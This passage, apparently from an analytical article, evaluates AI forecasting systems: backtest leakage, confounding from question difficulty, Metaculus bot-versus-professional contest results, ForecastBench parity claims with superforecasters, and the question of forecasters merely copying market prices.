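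That result is weak evidence for or against leakage. Brier scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, judging by FutureSearch's intervals, so an average over 64 questions has a margin of error of about 0.05. The live questions may also have been easier.

Live and backtest scores can differ largely because one set of questions is harder. Murphy found that differences between questions explained 62% of the variance in scores. Suppose a system scores 0.10 in a backtest and 0.15 live. If the human crowd went from 0.09 to 0.13 on the same questions, harder questions would probably explain about 0.04 of the 0.05 gap. This correction fails when a change in the world hurts the system and the crowd by different amounts. A live season also covers only one stretch of events, so a good score from a quiet summer does not show how the system would do in a financial crisis.

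The largest published estimate, the step of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff, also relies on live forecasts, but from two older models. Murphy's agent is an example of the problem with comparing different systems. In a backtest on 400 ForecastBench questions, it beat the live forecasts of a leading system from the company Cassi AI by 2.4 points on the Brier Index. That index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% gives 50 and perfect forecasts give 100. Some of the lead may come from the pages that got past Murphy's filter, and Murphy writes that the results do not establish live performance.

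Live results can also be worse than expected for reasons other than leakage. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 that beat the standard prompt when scored on closeness to the crowd's forecasts. But in live forecasting in fall 2025, the tuned prompt scored 2.76 points per question and the standard prompt scored 4.71. Closeness to the crowd was evidently a poor measure of how well a prompt would predict outcomes.

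### AI systems against expert forecasters

On live questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as teams of expert humans. The most recent evidence is from Metaculus, which has run six contests between a team of ten leading bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. It picks the bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the questions both teams answer doesn't affect the selection, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

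The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. The table combines results from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1.

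| Contest | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is inferred from the reported p-value of 0.935. The Pros' lead has almost disappeared, but contests of this size cannot show that the two teams are equal. The spring contest had 99 shared questions, enough to detect a Brier gap of at least about 0.07, again with a standard deviation of 0.25. Detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 12 such contests, or four years at three a year. Individual Pros still take the top four places and six of the top ten when Wilson ranks people and bots together.

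*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, with the bot laertes in first place. Bots and the public answer the same questions in the Cup. De Neufville works with a company that builds one of the competing bots.

ForecastBench gives a similar result with a weaker comparison. In 2024, superforecasters beat the best language model (p < 0.001). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

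The Institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and the newest models have not forecast any of the same questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the Institute says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are compared with human forecasts that have not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

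### Copying the market price

A system can also match human forecasters by copying their predictions, such as market prices. A live test does not prevent this, because market prices are public and using them is not temporal leakage. According to Murphy, Cassi's system and two others that led ForecastBench in April 2026 all had the market price in their prompts.

Forecasts that simply repeat the market price are hard to beat. On Murphy's 200 market questions, they scored 81.5 on the Brier Index. The best agent, Murphy's own, scored 83.8, which was not significantly better. In a pseudonymous post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it significantly after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters'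 median came closest to beating it.

A system that only copies the market price can therefore rank close to the top on market questions. ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid this problem because they have no market price to copy. In July 2026, seventeen AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the dataset questions, though the Institute notes that language models are especially well suited to looking up data and calculating base rates.

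Another remedy is to hide market prices from the agents. Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites in their backtest, and the leading agents still matched the market consensus on the 54 questions that had one. News articles can quote market odds, so blocking the sites may not hide prices completely.
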